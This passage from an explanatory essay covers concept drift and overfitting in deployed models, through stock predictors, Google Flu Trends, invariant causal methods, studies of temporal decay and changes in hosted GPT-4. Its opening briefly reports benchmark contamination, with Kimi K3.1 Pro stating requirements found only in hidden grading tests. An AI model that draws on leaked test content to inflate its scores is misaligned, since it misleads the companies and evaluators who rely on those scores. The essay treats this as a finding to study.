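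*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports that two models lost 13 and 16 points when researchers slightly modified a set of programming tasks. The models' familiarity with the original tasks could explain the drop, but the modified tasks could also have been harder. A more specific finding is that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated requirements that appeared only in the hidden grading tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In one example, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that a hidden test would check, though the task hadn't mentioned any.

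A company that chooses a model because of an inflated score may be disappointed by the model's performance in use and blame drift, even though the score was wrong from the start. Newer tests reduce this risk, but *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns that a recently published test can still be contaminated.

### Stock predictors before and after publication

In some cases, researchers can estimate both effects. Finance journals have published many characteristics of companies that seem to predict which shares will do well. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 of these predictors beyond the data in which they were first found. For most, they simulated buying the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the worst.

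| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study's data | 323 months | 0.582% | |
| After the data ended, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

(The estimated falls come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier record, so they differ slightly from what the averages imply.)

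Researchers who try many predictors and publish the ones that worked will publish some that worked only by luck, a form of overfitting known as data mining. Returns fell somewhat after the original data ended and fell further after publication, so neither luck nor investors' reactions to publication can explain the whole decline. Luck alone would have made the returns vanish as soon as the original data ended, while investors' reactions alone would not have lowered them until publication.

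The 26% fall is an upper bound on data mining because some investors probably learned of the predictors before publication, for instance from draft papers. Their trading would have reduced the returns, and that part of the fall would not be due to data mining. If data mining accounts for at most 26 points of the 58% fall, publication accounts for at least 32. Both bounds assume that nothing else changed the returns in the meantime. McLean and Pontiff found that the fall after publication remained when they allowed for general trends over time.

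The later fall is a form of drift that the predictions cause. When investors buy shares with good forecasts, the price rises and less profit is left for the next buyer. McLean and Pontiff found signs of this. After publication, investors traded the affected shares more and placed more bets against those with poor forecasts. Returns also fell further for predictors based on shares that are cheap to trade.

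Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, attribute more of the decay to overfitting. They rebuilt 72 published strategies and found that the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, fell by 43% on average after publication. The year of publication explained 30% of the variation in decay across strategies, but this could reflect either overfitting, because later researchers had searched more data, or drift, because later investors reacted faster. Signs of overfitting, such as complicated formulas and results that depended on a few observations, explained another 15%. Measures of how easily investors could exploit a strategy added almost no explanatory power.

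These results conflict less than they seem to. Falck and colleagues explain why some strategies decayed more than others, whereas McLean and Pontiff estimate the causes of the average fall. If trading cut every strategy's returns by a similar proportion, it would explain much of the average fall but none of the variation between strategies.

### Google Flu Trends

Critics blamed both drift and overfitting for the failure of Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008. It used the number of certain web searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for influenza-like illness, one to two weeks before the official figures appeared. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg et al., 2009) describes how Google screened 50 million common searches and kept the 45 that best matched past official figures. On a later season held back for testing, the estimates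 had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

The system then missed the first wave of the 2009 influenza pandemic, which began in spring. Google revised it, but its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011, as Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) report in *The Parable of Google Flu*. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, the estimates were about double the official figure.

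Lazer and colleagues gave two main reasons for Google Flu Trends' errors. The first was overfitting. With 50 million candidate search terms and only 1,152 official data points, many terms would match by chance. Google's engineers had already had to remove some about high school basketball, which is also seasonal. The second was that Google kept changing its search service. For example, it suggested related searches, which could make people search for flu terms more often without more of them being ill. That would be concept drift, because the same number of searches would then imply less illness.

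The held-back season suggests that drift, in the strict sense, was the larger problem. Searches that matched influenza only by accident should have failed in that season too. Searches that follow winter, such as those about basketball, would have passed because influenza also comes in winter, and then failed when a pandemic began in spring. Their correlation with influenza is real and repeats every year, but it has little autonomy, since it depends on influenza coming in winter. The test was weak, though, because it covered a single ordinary season and a high correlation doesn't rule out estimates that are consistently too high. Outsiders could not settle the matter because Google never published the full list of searches.

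### Choosing the aggregate with the best record

The same selection problem affects Goodhart's evidence. Central banks tended to target the monetary aggregates with the best past records, so some of the later deterioration would have happened without any targets.

Suppose a central bank compares three aggregates that each have a true correlation of 0.80 with incomes, and that chance typically moves each measured correlation by 0.05. The highest of the three measured correlations will be about 0.84 on average, and the other two will average about 0.78. In the next period, with no change in the economy or in policy, the expected measured correlation is 0.80 for all three. On average, the chosen aggregate's measured correlation will have fallen and those of the rejected aggregates will have risen, as Goodhart's law would seem to predict.

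But luck of this kind can only bring the chosen aggregate back to its true level, so it can't make a relationship collapse or keep the chosen aggregate below equally good rivals for long. In Britain, the banking reform of 1971 explains the breakdown for M3 better than selection does. For other countries, we would need records of the aggregates that central banks rejected to separate selection from the effect of targeting.

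### How to tell them apart

The most useful evidence is a set of fresh cases from the same period as the training data. Recht and colleagues could not get such cases for certain, because nobody had put part of the original images away. A model's owner can avoid this problem by setting aside a random part of the data at the start and using it only once. Comparing the model's results on three sets of data then narrows down the cause:

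| Training data | Fresh data, same period | Later data | Likely explanation | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | No sign of either problem | Keep checking |
| Good | Poor | Equally poor | Overfitting | More data, or a simpler model |
| Good | Good | Poor | Drift | Recent data |
| Good | Poor | Worse still | Both | Recent data and a simpler model |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | The model is too simple, or the outcome is hard to predict | A richer model or better inputs |
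| Good | Poor | Good | The fresh sample is unusual | Check how it was collected |

The differences have to be larger than chance would produce. If the lender sets aside 2,000 records, chance moves the estimated error by about 0.005, so the lender can detect the drift of 0.025 in the postcode example but not the overfitting of 0.003. Drift in the third row does not prove that the learned relation has failed, since the later cases may be harder to predict.

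Refitting a model on recent data to correct for drift can make overfitting worse. After the default rate rises to 11%, the lender might refit its postcode model on the latest month's 1,000 loans. These come from the current distribution, but there are only five per postcode, and the refitted model has an error of 0.117, compared with 0.100 for the outdated one. If the lender uses the same 1,000 loans to estimate a single default rate for everyone, the error falls to 0.098, almost the lowest possible when every applicant has the same risk.

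## Which correlations are most likely to survive?

A lender has to choose its model's features before deployment, without knowing what will change. A common approach in statistics and machine learning is to rely on the causes of the outcome, Y. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) explains that P(Y | direct causes) stays the same whatever happens to the other variables, as long as the mechanism that produces Y from those causes doesn't change. This applies Haavelmo's concept of autonomy to a predictive model. A correlation that runs through an effect of Y, or through a cause that Y shares with another variable, can break when something changes elsewhere.

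### A good predictor that fails

Suppose that money trouble makes people default. The lender can't observe money trouble, but it records whether applicants have a stable job and whether they have recently missed a phone bill. The causal graph is:

stable job → money trouble → default

money trouble → missed phone bill

Among applicants, 10% of those with stable jobs and 40% of those without are in money trouble. Half of the people in trouble default and nobody else does, which gives the familiar default rates of 5% and 20%. People in trouble miss a phone bill 80% of the time, and other people 5% of the time. A missed bill predicts default better than the job does, although it doesn't cause the default. Of the applicants who missed a bill, 38% default, compared with 2% of those who didn't.

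Phone companies then start to collect payments automatically. Now 5% of applicants miss a bill because of technical faults, whether or not they have money trouble. Jobs, money trouble and defaults do not change.

| Features in the model | Expected squared error before | Expected squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| Job | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Phone bills | 0.056 | 0.081 |
| Both | 0.055 | 0.078 |

After the change, forecasting 8% for everyone would give an error of 0.074, lower than that of either model that uses phone bills. But a lender that compared the three models on the old data would have chosen the one with both features.

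### Which changes break which relations

Barboza and colleagues classify drift by the part of the causal graph that changes. Exogenous drift changes a variable that has no causes within the graph. Endogenous drift changes how a variable depends on its causes, and they call it target drift if that variable is Y. Confounder drift changes how common a shared cause is. Structural drift adds or removes an arrow.

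The last three columns of the table show whether the default rate for a given value of each variable stays the same.

| Change | Type of drift | Money trouble | Job | Phone bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer applicants have stable jobs | Exogenous | Holds | Holds | Can change |
| Phone companies automate payments | Endogenous | Holds | Holds | Can change |
| Higher unemployment benefits keep people out of trouble | Endogenous | Holds | Can change | Can change |
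| Long illnesses, which cost people both jobs and money, become more common | Confounder | Holds | Can change | Can change |
| A new law makes it easier to walk away from debts | Target | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Variable-rate loans make market interest rates a new cause of default | Structural | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Money trouble is the safest predictor of default because it is the direct cause, but the lender can't observe it. A borrower's job affects default indirectly, so a change at any step between the two can alter their correlation. Any feature can become unreliable if the mechanism that produces defaults changes.

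### Invariant causal prediction

Lenders rarely know the whole graph. Peters and colleagues proposed invariant causal prediction, which searches for causes using data from several environments. An environment is a set of conditions under which someone collected data, such as one region or one year. The analyst doesn't need to know how the environments differ, but must assume that the differences don't directly affect the outcome.

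1. List every possible set of features, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the outcome depends on those features in the same way in every environment. Reject the set if it doesn't.
3. Report only the features that appear in every set that passed.

Suppose the lender has data from before the phone companies changed their billing, from after the change, and from a region that still has the old billing and where only 60% of applicants have stable jobs. The table shows the default rates for each set of features.

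| Features | Before | After | Other region | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 8% | 11% | Rejected |
| Job (stable, not stable) | 5%, 20% | 5%, 20% | 5%, 20% | Accepted |
| Phone bills (missed, paid) | 38%, 2% | 8%, 8% | 41%, 3% | Rejected |
| Both | Depends on both | Depends on job only | Depends on both | Rejected |

The method returns the job. Without data from the other region, it would have returned no features. The overall default rate is 8% both before and after the change, so the empty set would also have passed, and no feature would have appeared in every accepted set.

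If the true set of causes passes its test, step 3 can't report anything outside that set. A test at the 5% level wrongly rejects the true set at most 5% of the time, so the method reports a false cause at most 5% of the time. But it may miss many true causes, and with data from a single environment it can't identify any. Each extra feature doubles the number of sets to test, so 20 features give about a million. Peters and colleagues mainly considered cases where no hidden variable influences the outcome, which is a strong assumption for a lender.

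### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing sets of features makes little sense for photographs, where the features are pixels. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine a model trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so the model learns to recognise the landscape and then fails on a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cows are on grass in pictures from one country and 90% in pictures from another, the difference suggests that the landscape is an unreliable cue. Analysts lose this evidence if they mix the two sets of pictures together.

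Invariant risk minimisation looks for a way of summarising the input such that the same classifier, applied to that summary, is the best one in every environment. In its practical form, training minimises

Σ [R_e + λ × (s_e)²]

The sum runs over the environments. R_e is the model's error in environment e, and s_e is the rate at which that error changes when the model's output is scaled up slightly. If s_e isn't zero, stronger or weaker predictions would fit that environment better. A model that relies on the landscape incurs this penalty because no single weight on grass is best for both countries. λ sets how much the penalty counts.

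Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, which they coloured red or green. The model had to tell low digits (0–4) from high ones (5–9), but the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits, so a model that used only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. With ordinary training, the model was 87.4% accurate in the training environments and 17.1% accurate in the test environment. With invariant risk minimisation, the figures were 70.8% and 66.9%.

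In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved that this success is hard to extend. They assumed unlimited data from each environment, so small samples don't explain the failures they found. If the observed data are a linear mixture of stable and unstable features, the method finds the right predictor when there are more training environments than unstable features. Otherwise it relies on unstable features. Photographs may have thousands of unstable features, and researchers seldom have that many environments. If the mixture is non-linear, a model can satisfy the objective almost perfectly and look right in training, yet behave like an ordinarily trained model in environments that are different enough. If the unstable correlations are reversed in those environments, its accuracy is close to zero.

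Another problem is that several predictors may be invariant. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that invariant risk minimization can then pick the one that does best in the training environments, but that predictor may do badly in new ones.

Experiments were also disappointing. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight methods designed for new environments, including invariant risk minimisation. The study trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets, each time holding out one environment for testing. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

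Their results on coloured digits suggest one reason. When they used data from the test environment to choose settings such as λ, invariant risk minimisation had an average accuracy of 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training. When they used only the training environments, the figures were 51.8% and 52.0%. The method could avoid relying on colour, but only when its settings were chosen using data that a developer lacks before deployment. They say that in the other six datasets, the environment probably changes how the images look but not which label is correct. Those datasets are therefore a weaker test of how the method handles the kind of change it was meant for.

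### Causal features on real data

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested features rather than a particular method. For 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, they used published research and expert advice to sort the features by their likely relation to the outcome. In the diabetes task, for example, they classed 4 of the 25 features as clearly causal, such as education and past smoking. Another 13, such as obesity, were arguably causal because diabetes may also influence them. Six, such as high blood pressure, were probably effects.

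They then trained models on each set of features in some environments and tested them in others. Allowing for statistical error, models with all the features were the most accurate in both old and new environments in all 16 tasks. In seven tasks, the models restricted to clear causes did little more than predict the most common outcome. Using only causal features did not reduce the loss of accuracy in new environments, and in seven tasks the loss was significantly smaller with all the features. Adding effects to the causes improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks where Nastl and Hardt had identified effects.

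Missorting a few features could not explain these results. Nastl and Hardt drew 500 random sets of features for each task, and only a few, all in a task about pupils' answers, significantly beat the full set. Those sets all left out the skill that the question tested, which is surely a cause of whether the pupil answers correctly. Special causal methods didn't help either. Invariant causal prediction selected any features as causes in only one of the six tasks where they applied it.

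*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on eight datasets. The table gives the average accuracy of XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data.

| Features | Old environments | New environments | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 points |
| Causal and arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 points |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 points |

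Most of the gain comes from the arguably causal features. The remaining features add only 0.3 points in new environments, so these averages are stronger evidence against using only the few features that are certain to be causal than against using causal features in general.

### How both sides can be right

The theory protects against arbitrarily large changes, but most observed changes are smaller. Suppose only some of the lender's applicants have their phone payments collected automatically. The model that uses both jobs and phone bills remains more accurate than the one that uses jobs alone until about 65% of applicants have automatic payments. In a test below that share, a researcher would correctly conclude that the lender should keep the phone bills. Nastl and Hardt similarly found in simulations that causal features had the best accuracy only after a strong shift.

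The features that experts label causal may also be unstable. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three datasets with the largest performance gaps between models using all features and models using only causal ones. Many of the supposed causes, such as place of birth and race in predicting income, were among the features whose relation to the outcome varied most between environments. For many non-causal features, that relation hardly varied. The researchers infer that some of the experts' labels were wrong or that hidden variables influenced both the features and the outcome. When they simulated data in which the non-causal relations reversed, the causal model performed better.

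This reply mainly defends the theory, which Nastl and Hardt had accepted. They questioned whether its assumptions are realistic. If careful researchers can't identify the stable causes in well-studied data, a company's analysts may not be able to either.

Reddy and colleagues mostly blame hidden common causes. By the same argument, non-causal features can help because they may carry information about a cause that nobody recorded. In the first section's example, the default rate among applicants with stable jobs rose from 5% to 7.5% because fewer of them had savings, which the lender didn't record. Suppose the lender does record travel insurance, which is bought by 90% of people with savings and 10% of people without. Insurance has no effect on default, but as fewer applicants have it, their average forecast rises from 5% to 6.6%. Recording insurance therefore turns part of the concept drift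 into a covariate shift.

Reddy and colleagues have only indirect evidence that hidden common causes affect the real datasets. They found that the inputs, the outcomes and the relations between them all differed across environments, as one would expect if there were a hidden common cause. But a change in how the outcome is determined could produce much the same pattern. American states, for instance, have different eligibility rules for food stamps, one of the outcomes in these datasets.

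Finally, causal relations may hold only locally. Nastl and Hardt mention evidence that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California. An analyst who correctly identified class size as a cause in one state would still have made poor forecasts for the other.

Causal features are therefore worth using, despite their drawbacks, when someone expects a large change in a particular non-causal relation and knows the main causes of the outcome. Nastl and Hardt suggest this could apply to predicting deaths in a hospital that changes its clinical information system. A new system can change how staff record a patient's condition without changing the condition itself.

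### What to do before deployment

The lender should first record where and when each case arose. It can then leave out one region or year at a time, train on the rest and test on the part it left out. It should do this both for the model with all features and for one limited to plausible causes. If one of five regions already has automatic phone payments, the model with both features will have an error of about 0.078 there, compared with 0.070 for jobs alone. In the other four regions, the error will be about 0.055 with both features and 0.070 with jobs alone. An average over the five would favour the model that includes phone bills, but the lender can use the one bad result to decide what to investigate.

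But even a million records from five regions provide only five examples of how regions differ, and if none of the five has automatic payments, this test can't reveal the problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the test assumes new environments will vary in much the same way as the old ones. In their experiments, using it to choose a model's settings also worked less well than ordinary validation on the pooled training environments, although most of the difference came from the coloured digits.

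The lender can supplement the test by asking, for each important feature, why it predicts default and who could change that. Phone companies could change it for phone bills. If they have announced automatic payments for nearly all customers, the lender should drop the feature, however well it has worked so far. If they have no such plans, dropping it would raise the error from 0.055 to 0.070 and protect against a change that may never happen.

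A few labelled cases from the new environment can help more than further theory. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the best way to classify cartoons is to collect some labelled cartoons. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine such cases with causal knowledge. In its example, a model predicts skin cancer from two groups of causes and two groups of symptoms. The new patients have different skin tones, which alters the first group of symptoms, but nobody knows whether the second group has changed too. The analyst trains two models on the old data, one with only the causes and one that adds the second group of symptoms, and uses the new cases to choose between them.

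For linear models, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of new cases needed is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the models' expected errors in the new environment. The result assumes plenty of old data and limits on how much the inputs have changed. Picking the model with the lower error on the new cases may require a number proportional to 1/Δ². If the difference is ten times smaller, their procedure needs about ten times as many cases, while the simple comparison may need a hundred times as many. Large shifts tend to create large differences, so a few cases are often enough when the choice matters most. When the models are too close to tell apart, choosing the wrong one adds little error.

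## How much do deployed models decay in practice?

A lender deciding whether to drop a useful but fragile feature needs to know how much accuracy models usually lose. Published estimates range from almost nothing over several years to complete failure within a year. Most come from simulated deployments, in which researchers train a model on old records and test it on later ones. Nobody acts on these predictions, so the simulations leave out the feedback effects of performative prediction.

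### Broad studies

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues reported degradation in 91% of the cases they examined. They paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and temperature and humidity in Basel. For each of the 128 pairs, they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each time, they trained the model on one year of data, tested it after a randomly chosen interval, and divided its squared error then by its error at the time of training.

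The 91% figure is weak evidence of how large the problem is, because Vela and colleagues did not state how much the error had to grow to count as degradation. Some models stayed accurate for years, while others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. In one analysis, they called a model accurate while its squared error was less than double its initial value. If the outcome varies as much as before, a model that at first explains 80% of that variation explains only 60% once its error has doubled.

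Vela and colleagues' results are better explained by differences in how sensitive types of model are to the same drift, including drift too slow to notice in a graph of the outcome. The researchers concluded that ageing is separate from drift because they had chosen data without abrupt changes, and on the same data one type of model sometimes failed while another stayed accurate. But if the distribution had stayed the same, a fixed model would have had the same expected error at any age.

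*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) trained models on data up to a cut-off date and tested them on later data. Performance fell on all six tasks, by 4 points (recognising land use in satellite images) to 18.5 points (recognising the sex of pupils in American yearbook photos). The abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the six drops in the main table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of initial performance.

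Yao and colleagues included a dataset only if performance on it dropped substantially and gradually. They left out rainfall prediction because it showed no clear gap in performance, and a drug discovery task because performance dropped too suddenly. Their results therefore show how large decay can be, but not how common it is.

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, compared many types of neural network on three datasets. For each of a series of dates, they trained a new model on all the data up to that date and tested it on every later period. On yearbook photos from 1905 to 2013, the accuracy of convolutional networks, which pick out small local details, fell from about 93% to 79%. The steadiest model was a small, simple network whose accuracy fell from 69% to 62%.

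Holzinger and Colletti warn that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust. Even so, the convolutional networks were far more accurate on later photos, on average. The same happened when models predicted star ratings from Amazon reviews. The error of the networks that read each review word by word grew from about 0.70 to 0.82. A simpler model that ignored word order decayed less but ended slightly worse, at about 0.84. The simpler model would be the better choice only over very long gaps, where the curves crossed.

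### When the best possible model would also do worse

A rise in a model's error has two parts:

increase in error = increase in the lowest achievable error + increase in the model's excess over it

The lowest achievable error is the error of a model that predicts with the true P(Y|X) for the available inputs. This error can rise because the cases have become harder to predict, and retraining then cannot restore the old accuracy.

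In the first section's example of concept drift, both default rates went up, and the average error of the lender's old forecasts rose from 0.070 to 0.094. Even a lender that knew the new rates exactly would have an error of 0.093, so retraining could remove only 0.001 of the 0.024 increase. Retraining would still be worthwhile, because the lender has been undercharging both groups.

A model's measured accuracy can fall even when retraining has nothing to correct. Suppose a model's yes-or-no forecasts are right 90% of the time, whichever answer it gives, and no better forecasts are possible from its inputs. If clerks then start to record one outcome in ten wrongly, the measured accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, but the best forecast for each case stays the same. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) analyses how such changes in error relate to changes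 in the best decision rule. Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, point out that updating the model in this situation can do harm, because what it has already learned is still valid.

A model can also become outdated without losing accuracy. If its task becomes easier, it may stay at 80% accuracy while a new model would reach 90%, and tracking only the old model's accuracy would not reveal this gap.

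Nobody knows the lowest achievable error for real data, so researchers use a model trained on more recent data as a stand-in. Yao and colleagues trained a second model on data from all years and tested it on the later years. The table gives AUCs, multiplied by 100, for predicting deaths in hospital and percentage accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task | Old model, earlier years | Old model, later years | Model trained on all years, later years |
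|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of pupils in yearbook photos | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| Topic of news headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
| Field of research papers | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |

On five of the tasks, the second model did almost as well on the later years as the old model had done on the earlier ones. Most of the loss there came from the old model's age. For readmission, the second model did even worse than the old one. Yao and colleagues state that this comparison rules out harder test cases as the cause for every task, but the readmission result suggests that later readmissions were harder to predict. (Their description leaves open whether the second model had trained on some of the test cases. If it had, its scores are too high, which makes the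 poor result for readmission more telling.)

Fraud detection may be a similar case. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a fixed model's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four periods. F1 combines the share of a model's warnings that are correct with the share of frauds it catches. Retraining raised the score by at most 9.5%, which would bring 0.20 up to only about 0.22. Later frauds may have looked more like ordinary transactions, or they may have been rarer, which by itself lowers F1.

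Harder cases can't explain every decline. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a model that predicts which questions on the website Stack Exchange will attract a lot of engagement. Without retraining, its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 within 52 weeks. If the questions had merely become unpredictable, the AUC would have fallen towards 0.5, the value for guessing. A value clearly below 0.5 means the model tended to rank less engaging questions higher, so some of the relations it had learned had probably reversed.

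### How often does the learned relation change?

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much of the lost accuracy comes from changes in P(Y|X), using tables of census and traffic data. The method compares old and new cases with similar inputs. It attributes any accuracy lost among them to a change in P(Y|X), and the rest to the changed mix of inputs. Changes in P(Y|X) accounted for over half of the loss in 87% of the 169 pairs of datasets where accuracy fell by more than 8 points.

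Nearly all of these shifts were between places, however, and changes in P(Y|X) may matter less in shifts over time. A model that predicts who has public health insurance lost 16.5 points of accuracy when it moved from Nebraska to Louisiana, and 62% of that loss, about 10 points, came from changes in P(Y|X). For the same task, a model trained on 2010 data lost 6.4 points when tested on 2017 data, and only 13% of that loss, less than one point, came from changes in P(Y|X). Liu and colleagues suggest that places differ in economic and political factors that the data don't record, just as the lender's data didn't record savings. Such factors may change less within one place over seven years, but a single comparison over time can't establish that.

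*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in 2025) expands the study to eight datasets and 172 pairs. Changes in P(Y|X) are still the most common kind of shift, and methods designed to withstand shift did no better than ordinary ones.

*Real vs. Virtual Drift*, a 2026 conference paper by Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues, reached a more reassuring result for data that arrive over time. Vaquet and Hinder report that model error increased only marginally on the real datasets in that study. The study could confirm the common belief that concept drift does more damage than covariate shift only on synthetic data. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) found that ordinary models often outperform those that adapt when a detector signals drift. This could be because drift in real data is often mild, or because the detectors are unreliable.

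By contrast, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, found that a neural network for tabular data coped much better with covariate shift than with concept drift. Their tests partly used data from Liu and colleagues, in which most shifts are between places. Concept drift can therefore be very damaging when it is large, even if it is usually small from one year to the next.

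### A hospital model at a second site

Hospitals often buy models developed elsewhere, so a disappointing result may come from the move and not from the passage of time. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) separates the two effects for models that predict suicide attempts. The researchers trained a model for each year at MGB, a hospital group in Boston, and tested it there on data from later years. They also tested the models on each year's data from Duke, a hospital system in North Carolina. They define the ageing effect as

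ageing = (AUC of current model − AUC of old model) / (AUC of current model − 0.5)

Both models are scored on the same patients from the same year, so the difference between them can't come from that year's patients being harder to predict. Subtracting 0.5 in the denominator expresses the loss as a share of the current model's advantage over guessing.

Some invented AUCs show how the comparison works. Both models in the table come from the first hospital.

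| | Tested at the first hospital | Tested at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained this year | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Model trained five years ago | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The ageing effect is 0.03/0.30 = 10% at the first hospital and 0.02/0.22 = 9% at the second. Suppose the second hospital bought the older model because of a published AUC of 0.80 and now measures 0.70. Drift explains only 0.02 of that 0.10 shortfall. The other 0.08 comes from moving the model between hospitals, since even a new model from the first hospital would reach only 0.72 at the second. Recalibrating the model every year would not recover the loss from the move if the second hospital's patients or records differ in ways the model can't capture.

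Yao and colleagues' model for predicting deaths in hospital isolates the effect of time, because its data come from a single database of American hospital records. Its AUC was 0.91 for the years up to 2013 and averaged 0.73 for the later years. The published average and worst results imply values of roughly 0.80 for 2014–2016 and 0.66 for 2017–2019.

The loss may have come as much from a change in how hospitals coded illnesses as from changes in medicine. The model's inputs were ICD-9 diagnosis and treatment codes, and American hospitals switched to its successor, ICD-10, in October 2015. A model that has learned what the old codes imply may fail when hospitals record the same illnesses differently. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because the results for later years varied widely between three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.09.

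### Student models across five school years

Lee and colleagues tested models that predict whether a pupil will answer the next exercise correctly, using records from an online learning platform for the school years 2019–20 to 2023–24. They trained each model on samples of 50,000 assignments from one year and tested it on other samples from that year and on every later year. They kept sample sizes equal so that years with more data would not produce better models. They also removed rarely used problem sets, so that unfamiliar exercises would be less likely to explain a decline.

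| Model | What it uses | Fitted parameters | Approximate loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | Estimated mastery of each skill | 2,012 | 0.03 |
| Performance factors analysis | Counts of right and wrong answers for each skill | 1,208 | 0.05 |
| Self-attentive model (SAKT-E) | The sequence of individual exercises | 12.4 million | 0.17 |

SAKT-E, the most complex model, lost the most AUC, but it is also the only one of the three that learns about individual exercises. The other two learn about skills, which may be more stable. A skill-based version of the same self-attentive model, with about 263,000 parameters, also declined, but it lost less AUC than SAKT-E.

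The number of users on the platform rose from about 228,000 in the first year to 437,500 in 2020–21, during the pandemic, and fell to 51,000 by 2023–24. The share of correct answers fell from 72.8% to 66.0% over the same period. Only the first and last years are four years apart, so the results for the oldest models depend on comparing a year disrupted by school closures with 2023–24. A study that started in another year might find a different rate of decay.

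All the models' F1 scores fell steadily as they aged, but the falls in AUC are better evidence that the models had become less able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Unlike AUC, F1 depends directly on p, the share of correct answers. A rule that predicts that every answer will be correct has an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p). Its score would fall from 0.84 to 0.80 between the first year and the last, although it has learned nothing that could become outdated.

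### Language models that the provider can change

A language model hosted on its provider's computers can perform worse over time because the world changes, as any other model can. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) compares a model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month, and shows a widening gap between them. It lists GPT-4 and Gemini among the large models that such decay affects.

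But the provider can also replace the model, change its hidden instructions or add filters. A company that uses the model to sort customers' emails may then get different results even though the emails and the correct answers are the same. A user who monitors only accuracy could mistake this for drift, but it is not drift as defined in the first section, since P(X,Y) has not changed.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In their first results, the model's accuracy at judging whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

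Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime, so a model that couldn't recognise primes would score 100% if it always answered "prime" and 0% if it always answered "not prime". The fall in accuracy therefore showed a change in behaviour but not necessarily a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues later added an equal number of composite numbers, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve.

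A second result had a similar weakness. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. This would break software that ran the output directly, but a person copying the code would hardly notice. Newer models have since replaced both versions, so the study is now mainly evidence that a hosted model can change substantially in three months.

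A user can check for such changes by sending the same questions at intervals and comparing the answers one by one. Suppose that, on a set of 1,000 questions, the model now misses 60 it used to get right and gets right 30 it used to miss, so its accuracy has fallen by 3 percentage points. If gains and losses were equally likely, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of √90, or about 9.5 questions, so a difference of 30 is unlikely to be due to chance.

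It helps to keep the full answers, which can show whether the model has lost an ability or only changed its format, and to keep the questions private so they don't leak.

### Why the estimates disagree

Studies of the same data can give very different figures. Yao and colleagues had a model sort research papers into 172 fields by title, and its accuracy fell by 7.8 points. Holzinger and Colletti took papers from the same online archive but used only seven fields and gave their models the abstracts as well. Most of their models lost only about 3 points, measured in AUC rather than accuracy. Their models also relied on an existing language model that had already learned much of the vocabulary of later papers.

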